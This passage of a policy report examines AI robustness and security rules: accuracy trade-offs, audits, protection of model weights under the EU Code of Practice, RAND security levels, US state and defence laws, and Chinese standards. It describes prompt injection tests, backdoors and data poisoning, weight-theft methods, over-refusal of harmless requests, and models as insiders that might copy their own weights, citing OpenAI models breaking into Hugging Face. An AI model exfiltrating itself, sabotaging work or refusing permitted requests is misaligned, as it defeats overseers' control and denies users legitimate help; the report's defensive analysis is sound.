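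Robustness is even harder to prove for language, because no simple measure of the distance between two texts matches the difference in their meaning. Tamponi and colleagues mention research that measures how many words can change before a text classifier changes its answer. But a prompt injection can add whole paragraphs, and every word may look harmless. Proofs are most useful for small components with well-defined inputs, such as a classifier that reads a few sensors. Developers can't prove what a chatbot will write, but they can sometimes prove properties of the software around it, such as that the chatbot can't send an email without approval.

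### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Researchers disagree about whether a more robust model must be less accurate on ordinary data. Some argue that it must, because training a model to ignore the patterns attackers exploit also removes information that helps with ordinary cases. Tamponi and colleagues also cite evidence that batch normalisation, a common training technique, makes models more accurate but leaves some easier to attack.

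Those who disagree think better design and better data can achieve both. Tamponi and colleagues note that some model designs handle the trade-off better than others, and that large, varied datasets help models cope with noise and unfamiliar data. The case is strongest for accidental disturbances. For example, training on images from many scanners may make a system more accurate in most hospitals, because few use only the scanner in the original dataset.

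For language models, the equivalent drawback is refusing harmless requests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests but complies with only 81.5% of harmless ones. Nasr and colleagues found that detectors could not catch many successful injections without raising many more false alarms, because the injections looked like ordinary office instructions. OpenAI, however, reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. Astra is also more capable in general, so this does not show that robustness training had no drawback. Capability alone does not explain the result either, since Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's score on a science test and its resistance to injection.

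The evidence suggests that training a given model on a given dataset to resist attacks lowers its accuracy on clean inputs, at least when the attacks are strong, but that developers can offset the loss with better models and data. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose retraining changes the invented classifier's accuracy from 95% to 91% on clean images and from 61% to 80% under attack. The retrained version is more accurate overall only if attackers alter more than about 17% of the images. A hospital would probably keep the original, while an insurer that receives many doctored images might not. Average accuracy can still mislead, because attackers choose the cases where a wrong answer benefits them most.

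### What auditors could check

An audit is broader than a test because the auditor has to judge whether the evidence as a whole supports the provider's claims. A vague claim such as "the system is robust" can't be checked. Owotogbe and colleagues say a claim should name the system or component, the behaviour that must hold, the conditions, and an acceptance criterion. For example, a provider might claim that its tumour detector finds at least 85% of tumours in images from three named scanners, with noise up to a stated level. The invented classifier, which found 50% of tumours in noisy images, would fail this criterion.

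A claim about attacks needs more detail. The auditor should ask what the attackers knew about the defence, how many attempts they had, how long they worked, whether they could adapt, and who decided which attacks succeeded. Many tests leave that decision to another AI model. Nasr and colleagues, who warn that such models can be fooled, checked all their successful attacks by hand. An auditor could at least check a sample.

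An auditor's access limits what they can find. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish between querying the system from outside, inspecting the model's weights and internal calculations, and seeing related material such as code, data and internal test results. The internal test results may be the most valuable for checking a provider's claims, because they can reveal tests the provider ran but did not report. To test resistance to attacks, an auditor could also hire testers, tell them how the defence works, and give them a fixed budget and scenarios the developer has not seen.

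Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, match the Act's requirements to checks of two kinds. Controls are procedures and safeguards, while tests measure how the system behaves. Their list for robustness and safety has two controls, backup components and a way to hand over to a person. It also has five tests:

- stress testing with extreme loads and unusual cases
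- detecting changes in incoming data
- deliberately causing faults, for example by cutting off a component
- red-teaming
- checking whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right

This list covers accidental failures better than most attack research does, and an auditor without specialist knowledge could follow it. But several entries require only that something exists or has taken place. A provider could satisfy the entry on red-teaming with a weak test, or with a strong one that the system failed. The list would be much more useful if each entry also required a result and a pass mark.

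Auditors should also test the complete system, since that is what the Act regulates. OpenAI's published jailbreak tests, for example, deliberately leave out the safeguards it uses in its products. A buyer needs results for the model alone, which show what happens if those safeguards fail, as well as results for the whole system, which show what a user or attacker faces.

Owotogbe and colleagues compiled a list of audit requirements from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate it. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, and the practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on outside components and suppliers. Practitioners therefore found the list sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow it find more failures.

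Audit results also go out of date, for example when a hospital replaces its scanners, a provider updates the model, or researchers publish a new kind of attack. An audit report should therefore state which changes would require a new test, and the provider should keep the old test data so the auditor can compare results.

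## What must developers do to protect the most capable models?

Attack tests and audits measure how a system handles faulty or hostile inputs. For the most capable models, lawmakers also worry that somebody will steal the model or tamper with it. A developer can filter requests and close abusive accounts only while the model runs on servers it controls. The EU, three US states and AI companies therefore have separate rules for protecting the model, especially its weights.

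Leading models are attractive to steal because training one costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. RAND counts one clear leak of a leading model and a second, debatable one, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

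A saboteur who alters the weights or the training data before release could plant a backdoor in every product that uses the model, without stealing anything.

### The duty in Article 55

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The duty has applied since August 2025, well before Article 15 takes effect.

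Article 55 names cybersecurity but not robustness, so an update that makes a model erratic does not by itself breach point (d), though an unguarded server room might. The article also doesn't define "adequate". Recital 115 mentions weights, algorithms, servers and datasets as things to secure, but most of the detail is in Commitment 6 of the Code of Practice.

The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter intended it for about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier to contest. Otherwise, companies far behind the leaders would need protection designed for models that foreign intelligence services might want.

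The Code, whose text is also on the Future of Life Institute's site, states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office could therefore accept that a signatory had followed every measure and still find its protection inadequate, though the Office would need to explain its decision.

### Naming the attackers

Commitment 6 first requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the signatory expects. The signatory must also consider its models' current and expected capabilities, because more capable models attract more skilled thieves.

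The Code does not explicitly list foreign governments as attackers. A company could in theory leave them out by declaring that it doesn't expect them to attack, but the developer of a leading model would struggle to defend that. The Code also leaves the company to decide how much effort by a government attacker it should plan for, which is a harder question.

Protection must cover the model's whole lifecycle, including training, but companies may add security measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. Staging is reasonable for an early training run that produces a weak model, but risky if capabilities increase faster than builders can refit a data centre.

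The exemption for models weaker than one that anyone can download needs a clearer test. A model might be worse than a downloadable one at most tasks but better at finding flaws in software, and the Code doesn't specify which capabilities to compare. The Code does instruct signatories to interpret every commitment in light of its aim of controlling systemic risks, so the sensible comparison is between the capabilities that create those risks. On that reading, the model that is better at finding flaws would still need protection. The exemption comes from the Code, and Article 55 has no equivalent.

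### From the login page to the data centre

Appendix 4 of the Code lists security objectives and a measure for each. The first group covers ordinary office security. Signatories must keep intruders off the network, for example with multi-factor authentication, and must filter suspicious email, restrict removable media such as USB sticks, and install software updates. These measures are not specific to AI, but a thief is more likely to start by stealing an employee's password than by attacking the model directly.

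The second group protects unreleased weights. The company keeps a registry of every device and location that holds a copy, so it knows what to protect. Software raises an alert if someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage. Weights need encryption with at least 256-bit security in storage and in transit, which leaves an attacker about 10^77 possible keys to guess from. Attackers will therefore try to steal the key instead, so the Code calls for companies to keep keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip built for that purpose.

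A computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so encryption alone doesn't protect them during use. The Code allows decryption only for legitimate use, and only in memory that doesn't keep its contents. Where appropriate, companies should also use confidential computing, in which the processor sets aside an area that other software on the machine can't read. The hardware can produce evidence of what is running there, so the company can release the decryption key only to approved code. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this technique, but RAND judged it not ready for production in mid-2024. The Code's "as appropriate" wording gives companies room to wait for the technique to mature.

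Employees and programs still need some access to the weights, so the third group covers interfaces. The company approves each person and program individually and checks the list at least every six months. Security staff or automated tools review the code of any interface that can reach the weights. The Code also suggests limiting how fast data can leave.

A limit on transfer speed works because model weights are large. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over a connection that carries 1.25 gigabytes a second. If the interface let out only 1 megabyte a second, the copy would take about 23 days, which gives the security team a much better chance of noticing. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would do little against thieves and a lot of damage to legitimate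 work. Whether a limit is worthwhile probably depends on the interface, since a low limit would disrupt a research tool that returns short answers less than a service with millions of customers.

The fourth group covers insiders, with background checks on people who could access the weights and training on how to spot and report a colleague who may be a threat. It also treats the model as a possible insider that might copy its own weights out or sabotage other work. The suggested measure is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the model's code can reach. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so developers can't assume a model will stay where they put it. Signatories must also check training data for signs of tampering, which is one of the few measures in the appendix aimed at sabotage rather than theft.

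The last group is meant to show that the others work. The Code expects reviews, simulated attacks, monitoring and a secure channel for outsiders to report security problems. But the objective of independent validation applies only "if internal expertise is inadequate". An overconfident company, the kind that most needs outside review, could therefore skip it by judging its own experts good enough.

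### Substitute measures and the report to the AI Office

Signatories must meet the objectives in Appendix 4, but they can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For example, a company might ban removable media from a building instead of writing a policy on their use. This suits companies with unusual data centres and lets signatories adopt better techniques without waiting for a new edition of the Code.

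The company must justify each substitution in its Model Report to the AI Office. The report also describes the Security Goal, all the security measures, and how they meet the goal. It must explain how far the measures match international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's report, which the Code gives as an example. The company also includes any available outside reviews of its security, subject to confidentiality, and describes any new or substantially changed safeguards it plans for the next six months.

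The company should give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. For its most capable models, it generally sends an update at least every six months. The first report can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim version. The interim version must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable but can omit the detailed description of security, so the AI Office may not learn how the company protects the model's weights until after the model is on the market.

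### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale gives companies and officials a common way to describe how strong protection is. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker. The scenarios in the table are illustrations, and the controls come from RAND's lists.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example | A control added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist tries the same leaked password at thousands of companies | Multi-factor authentication |
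| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A hacker sends staff a fake login page and moves on if it fails | Weights stored only on servers, not on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | An angry engineer tries to copy the weights before quitting | Access only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | An intelligence agency uses a software flaw that nobody else knows about | Limits on output speed built into hardware |
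| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A major power spends years getting an agent hired and tampering with equipment | Storage on a completely isolated network |

To build the scale, RAND's team interviewed about 30 security and AI experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. The experts estimated which attackers could carry out each one. The team then assigned the defences against each method to the lowest security level whose attackers could realistically use it. Eight of the methods are probably beyond any attacker weaker than those SL4 is meant to stop, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them.

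The levels are cumulative, and each requires defences against every kind of attack available to the attackers it is meant to stop. Spending more on software security doesn't compensate for weak physical security. RAND also calls for independent layers of defence, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one unexpected failure doesn't expose the weights.

The evidence is better for the lower levels than for the higher ones. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. For the higher levels, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. Governments rarely reveal their best attacks, so outsiders have little data to settle these disagreements. RAND called SL5 "currently not possible"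 in 2024 and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. Nevo, RAND's lead author, later proposed a national programme to achieve SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

The Code doesn't require any particular RAND security level. The attackers it names, non-state outsiders and insiders, are roughly those SL3 is meant to stop. Its measures come from several levels. They include confidential computing and integrity tests for staff, which RAND lists under SL4, but leave out much else that SL4 requires, such as building critical protections into hardware. A signatory could implement all the Code's measures and still be unable to stop a capable intelligence agency.

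RAND's scale is also narrower than the Code, because it covers theft of weights but not sabotage. Some valuable secrets aren't in the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the five levels to knowledge about how to build models, which a rival could use to train its own. It identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge. People can pass on some of this knowledge in a brief conversation, which encryption and speed limits do little to prevent.

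### What California, New York and Illinois require

California passed the first of three similar state laws in September 2025. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. The law's duty concerning model weights covers only large developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

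A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Among other topics, the framework must address cybersecurity practices to protect "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers both sabotage and theft, whether by employees or outsiders. The law doesn't define "unreleased", but the natural reading includes a model that customers can use online but can't download.

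SB 53 requires the developer to describe its security practices in a published framework and then follow them. It doesn't require encryption, a registry of copies or a particular security level. A company that commits to little therefore takes on a small duty, although it must also explain how it incorporates recognised standards and industry best practice. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about following the framework. If the company makes a material change, such as dropping a security commitment, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

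The company may remove details that would help attackers. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full text for five years. This is a fair compromise, but the public may learn little more than that the company encrypts its weights and limits access to them.

SB 53's reporting rule has a large gap. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. If a spy copies the weights and hides them, the developer normally has nothing to report until serious harm follows. Under the EU Code, the developer would have five days to report the theft itself. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, puts SB 53's maximum civil penalty at $1 million, a small sum for a company with at least $500 million in revenue.

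New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and the governor signed amendments to it on 27 March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026) reports that the amendments narrowed "large frontier developer" to companies above the same $500 million threshold. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that developers must register by 1 January 2027 and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for cases that pose no imminent danger to life. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

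Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), finds that its definitions and structure closely match those of California's law and New York's amended one. A large developer can therefore expect much the same duty to protect model weights in all three states. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, has published a template that combines SB 53's requirements with those of the EU Code, so a developer could use one document for both.

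The main addition in Illinois is a yearly independent audit. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the audits start on 1 January 2028 and that auditors need expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts. They will assess whether the company substantially complies with the law and whether its internal controls work. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted report. Because the law sets no minimum level of protection, an audit is more likely to reveal that a company never built the protection it described than that the protection was too weak from the start.

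The three laws may have a national effect even without an act of Congress. Another law firm's analysis, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and argues that the three laws have effectively created a national standard. That is plausible for published frameworks, since a company won't write a different one for each state. It is less true of security, where the standard is mostly what each company has promised.

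### What the companies promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all link security requirements to what a model can do. Anthropic first applied ASL-3, the third tier of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, presents many of the plans for stronger safeguards as public goals rather than hard commitments.

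OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set two main thresholds. Models with "High" capability in a dangerous field needed sufficient safeguards before release, and models with "Critical" capability also needed them during development. The second rule matters more for preventing theft, because someone can steal a model months before its release. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale most directly. Its February 2025 version recommended SL2 for models that could substantially help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

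These policies are hard to compare because they use different triggers and companies reveal little about what they have built. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, a speaker said that developers' actual security levels are not public and that he could only estimate them. He said weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which would fail RAND's SL2. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, one of the two people who worked part-time on Anthropic's security in 2022 argued that the companies were not yet ready for state-backed attackers. The field changes quickly, so both talks are weak evidence about late 2026, but they do show why companies' published promises need outside checks.

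### When the attacker has AI too

RAND defined its levels by what attackers could do in 2024, and AI is changing that. Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers who have fewer resources than states. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that his company's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how dangerous leading models can be to cybersecurity. He thinks such models could disrupt the financial sector and critical infrastructure.

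RAND's scale separates criminals from states partly by money and expertise, a distinction that cheap and skilled AI attackers would undermine. RAND also notes that many attempts make it more likely that one will succeed. If an AI agent could attempt a break-in for $200, a criminal group could make 100 attempts for $20,000. If the agent could also find new flaws in well-maintained software, a company would need some SL4 defences to stop SL3 attackers. A thief could also use a stolen model to steal the next one, which would make the first theft more harmful than it looks.

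Defenders can use the same models to find security flaws first, and they have an advantage because they can inspect their own code. But they have to repair what they find, and some repairs involve hardware. The Code partly allows for this by requiring a company to update its Model Report when it has reason to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. A company whose case assumes that criminals can't find new software flaws should recheck it whenever the available models improve.

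On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes him as saying the time would help "improve the security guarding its model weights" as well as the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions). According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei also wants the law to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

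Six weeks is enough to cut the number of people with access, close unnecessary interfaces and test the alarms, but RAND thinks rebuilding a data centre around isolated networks and special hardware could take years. The delay suggests that a leading developer considered its security insufficient for its next model, but it is weaker evidence that the problem will be solved by January.

### Models that anyone can download

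All these protections lose their purpose when a developer publishes a model's weights. RAND sees no value in guarding individual copies of a public model, Commitment 6 stops applying once the weights are published, and California's duty covers only unreleased weights. The decisive security choice for an open-weight model is whether to release it, and a signatory of the Code must judge the systemic risk acceptable before doing so.

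Companies publicly disagreed over open weights in July 2026, amid reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose first signatories included Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 signatories by early August, including OpenAI.

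The letter concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. On security, it argues that closed models aren't automatically safe, since thieves can breach them and outsiders can't see them fail. It also argues that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. When attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar strength, and open weights let many teams find and fix flaws.

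In a reply that Anthropic published, Amodei denied ever seeking a ban on open-weight models and agreed that they widen access and increase competition. But he considered it at least as likely that powerful open models would help attackers more than defenders. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone produce a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

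The letter is right that closed weights can leak, but a spy who steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, so the theft gives it to one more government. Publication gives it to everybody, including people who could never have broken into a data centre. The comparison with open-source software is also limited. When volunteers find a flaw in a program, users can install the repaired version. A developer can publish a safer model too, but somebody who wants the dangerous version will keep the old copy.

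Amodei's case is strongest for abilities that favour attackers and weakest for ordinary models, whose openness brings wide benefits at little risk. Both sides have money at stake, since many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that benefit from free models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Testing before release fits the evidence better than a general rule for or against openness. The tests would have to be strict, because an open release cannot be undone, and testers would need to remove the model's refusals first, as any hostile user would.

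## What do governments outside the EU require?

Few governments outside the EU have a general law on AI security. The United States relies on guidance and purchasing conditions, while China uses a broad cybersecurity law and detailed technical standards. South Korea has a new AI law with low fines. Japan, Singapore and the UK publish guidelines, and ETSI turned the UK's voluntary code into a standard.

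| Instrument | Does it bind? | Whom it covers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: NIST guidance | No | Anyone who chooses to use it | Nobody, unless a contract or law refers to it |
| US: section 1513 of the 2026 defence act | Through contracts, once the department changes its purchasing rules | Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Defense Department | Probably the existing certification scheme for contractors |
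| US: medical device law | Yes | Makers of devices that can connect to the internet | The regulator, before sale |
| China: Cybersecurity Law | Yes | Network operators and suppliers | Authorities, with fines of up to RMB 10 million |
| China: generative AI standard | Formally no, but it supports compulsory registration | Providers of generative AI to the public | Assessors, who review records and sample outputs |
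| China: AI Safety Governance Framework | No | Developers, users and regulators | Nobody directly |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Yes | Developers of very large models and operators of "high-impact" AI | The science ministry, with fines of up to 30 million won |
| Japan: business guidelines | No | Developers, providers and business users | The company itself |
| Singapore: guidelines on securing AI | No | Organisations that own or run AI systems | The company itself |

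### American guidance and presidential orders

The US Congress has not passed a general AI security law, but three states require large developers to publish how they protect their most capable models. Most of the technical detail at the federal level comes from NIST, whose guidance is voluntary.

US presidents can act faster than Congress by issuing executive orders, but these mainly direct federal agencies. An order can bind companies only through powers that Congress has already granted, and the next president can cancel it. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report how they protected their model weights and the results of their attack tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

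The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that agencies promote AI that is secure by design, fund research on robustness and set up a centre for sharing information about threats to AI, but it gives companies no new duties. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reports that Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 to speed up the use of AI in cyber defence. This differs from protecting AI systems, though a tool that finds flaws in ordinary software can also find them in the software around a model.

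The administration has also made private arrangements with companies. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes work on secret safety measures and reports that lawmakers criticised the strategy as "ad-hoc". Keeping the details of a defence secret can be justified, but buyers can't rely on measures they don't know about, and smaller developers can't copy them.

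### How a contract clause can do the work of a statute

US federal AI security requirements are becoming binding in defence purchasing. Congress sets military policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act. Section 1513 of the act for 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), became law on 18 December 2025. It orders the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI that the department acquires, and then to make contractors follow it.

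Suppose a company sells the US military a system that recognises vehicles in satellite images. Congress has ordered the Defense Department to change its purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, but has not ordered the company to do anything. Once the rules change, the department's contracts will contain a security clause, which the company must accept to make the sale. If it signs and then leaves the model's weights on an unprotected server, it has broken the contract and may lose the work. If it knowingly lied about its security to get paid, it can owe the government three times the loss under the False Claims Act.

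Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the framework is also meant to become part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which defence contractors must show that they meet security requirements before they win certain contracts. For more sensitive work, outside assessors check them. Using this scheme would let the department check compliance without creating a new inspectorate for AI.

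The framework has to cover insider threats, supply chain risks, data poisoning, tampering by adversaries and theft, as well as continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Its definition of the technology includes source code, training data, training methods, model weights and the finished system. A company therefore can't comply by securing only the copy it delivers if someone could steal the same weights from its offices.

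The most capable systems face the strictest requirements and should get protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. Section 1513 specifies the level of protection more precisely than the EU's Code of Practice, which lets each signatory decide which attackers to plan for. But it also directs the Secretary to weigh the downsides of slowing AI development, so the final rules could be much milder.

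Robustness gets far less attention than security. The list in section 1513 does not cover noise, broken sensors or changed conditions. A vehicle-recognition system that fails in fog might satisfy every security clause, and the department would need a separate performance requirement to reject it.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rule. Its only fixed date is for a progress update to Congress, due within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. Until the department changes its purchasing rules, the section binds only the Secretary, not the companies.

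Two other sections of the same act deal with the department's own practices. Section 1512 calls for a department-wide AI security policy and a report on threats and protections by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*. The Washington Examiner adds that the report must identify gaps and any need for more authority or money. Section 1533 sets up a team to create compulsory assessments of the models the department uses, according to the advocacy group ARI.

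In October 2026, senators from both parties proposed a bill that would go further by having the Secretary create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The proposal suggests that some senators do not expect the 2026 act to give the department enough information about the commercial models it already uses.

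Security requirements in defence contracts can also affect commercial services, because a company that serves both kinds of customer from the same data centre will often find it cheaper to protect everything to the higher standard. ARI, which lobbied for the purchasing requirements, argues that they give vendors a market reason to build security in from the start. That is plausible for a company that needs defence contracts, but a start-up that sells chatbots to shops has no such reason. A large developer can also run a separate, better protected copy for the government and leave its commercial service unchanged.

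### Older laws that cover AI without naming it

Some US federal laws apply to AI companies because of the products they sell. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, covers medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A tumour-detection system that receives images over a hospital network would normally fall under it, although the section does not mention AI.

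The maker must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, and a list of the device's software components. It must also have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and must supply updates. The FDA checks this before the device goes on sale and can turn down an application that lacks the required information. An American maker of a tumour detector thus already faces a binding security check, while the EU's Article 15 will not apply to such a device until August 2028. (The EU's own medical device law already has some security requirements, so European patients are not left without any.)

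A company can meet the wording of a general law with general measures, which may not address threats specific to AI. For example, a list of software components shows which version of an image-processing library the detector uses, but not whether somebody poisoned the training images. The FDA has tried to fill this gap with guidance on how the existing legal obligation applies to AI. In its January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, the agency discusses data poisoning, evasion and model theft, and asks makers to explain how they deal with such threats.

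### China's Cybersecurity Law

China's amended Cybersecurity Law came into force on 1 January 2026. The amendment added an article on AI, Article 20, which places no direct duties on companies. In CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), the article commits the state to supporting AI research, data resources and computing power, and to strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision.

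The articles that do bind AI companies don't mention AI. Article 23 applies to network operators, including companies that provide online services such as chatbots. They must guard against intrusions, back up and encrypt important data, and keep network logs for at least six months. Under Article 24, a supplier that discovers a vulnerability in its product must act immediately, tell users and report it to the authorities. The law doesn't distinguish between a programming error and a weakness that a model has learned, although a provider may only be able to limit a learned weakness by adding a filter or restricting the service.

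Operators of critical infrastructure have additional duties. Article 33 lists finance, energy and transport among the important sectors. A bank whose lending system counts as critical infrastructure must run background checks on staff in key positions, whether or not AI makes the lending decisions.

China has raised its maximum fines for network operators, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). A critical infrastructure operator can now be fined up to RMB 10 million (about US$1.43 million), ten times the old limit, if its failure has especially grave consequences. Other network operators can be fined up to RMB 2 million, twenty times the old limit, for consequences such as a large data leak. These fines apply only after serious harm has occurred. They are also small for a large technology company, and unlike the EU's, they don't rise with turnover.

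### One standard for content and security

China's more specific AI requirements are in technical standards, whose vocabulary differs from the EU's. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so translations of the same standard can differ. GB/T 45654-2025's own English title uses "basic security requirements", while CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates the same words as "basic safety requirements" because most of the standard concerns accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate sabotage.

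The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so one *anquan* standard can cover matters that European law puts in separate articles. GB/T 45654, which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets requirements for training data, model outputs, attacks on the model and the separation of computer systems. "GB/T" marks it as a recommended standard, but it supports the registration that China requires of generative AI services able to influence public opinion, so a provider that ignores it risks being unable to launch. According to China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026), companies had registered more than 700 generative models by the end of 2025.

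The clearest numerical threshold concerns outputs. An assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank and counts the acceptable answers:

pass rate = acceptable answers ÷ questions asked, which must be at least 90%

An answer fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks, including inciting subversion, discrimination, breach of trade secrets and, for services such as medical information, serious factual error. A chatbot passes if at least 90% of its answers are acceptable, so it can give up to 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000.

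The standard pools all 31 risks into one score, so a chatbot can score well overall while failing completely on one of them. The smallest permitted bank has 2,000 questions, of which only 50 must cover discrimination against people with health problems. A random draw of 1,000 would include about 25 of these. The chatbot could give a discriminatory answer to all of them and still score about 97.5% if it answered every other question acceptably.

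The standard also tests for excessive caution. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a second set that it should answer, so a model that refused everything would fail. Article 15 of the EU AI Act has no comparable figures.

The provider must sample each source of training data before collecting from it and again afterwards. It can't use a source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". This does little against data poisoning, because an attacker needs only a small number of altered examples to plant a backdoor, and none of them has to contain anything illegal.

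Other clauses of the standard deal with attacks. Providers must check regularly for backdoors, audit the code they build on, and monitor inputs for injection attacks and data theft. They must also keep the computers that train the model separate from those that answer users, so that someone who breaks into the public service does not gain direct access to the training data. None of these requirements has a numerical pass mark. For backdoors, for example, the assessor reviews the provider's technical plans and its records of searching for them and dealing with any it found, so a provider with a poor detector could pass if its records were in order.

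China's combined standard tests content but, for security, mostly requires documentation. Politics helps explain why. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) finds that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. The combined approach gives a provider one set of records and one assessment, but a buyer should not read a 90% pass rate as evidence that the system resists attack.

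### From framework to standard in China

China also publishes a broader, non-binding document on AI risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework, prepared under the guidance of the country's main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, pairs each type of risk with technical countermeasures. Sheehan and Singer consider it China's first authoritative discussion of the risks of open-weight models, including the risk that a defect in a popular base model can spread to every product that other companies build on it. They find the countermeasure for this risk disappointing because it only calls for better assessment of how such flaws spread. The framework is more concrete on loss of control, where it suggests circuit breakers and a one-click way to stop a system in extreme situations.

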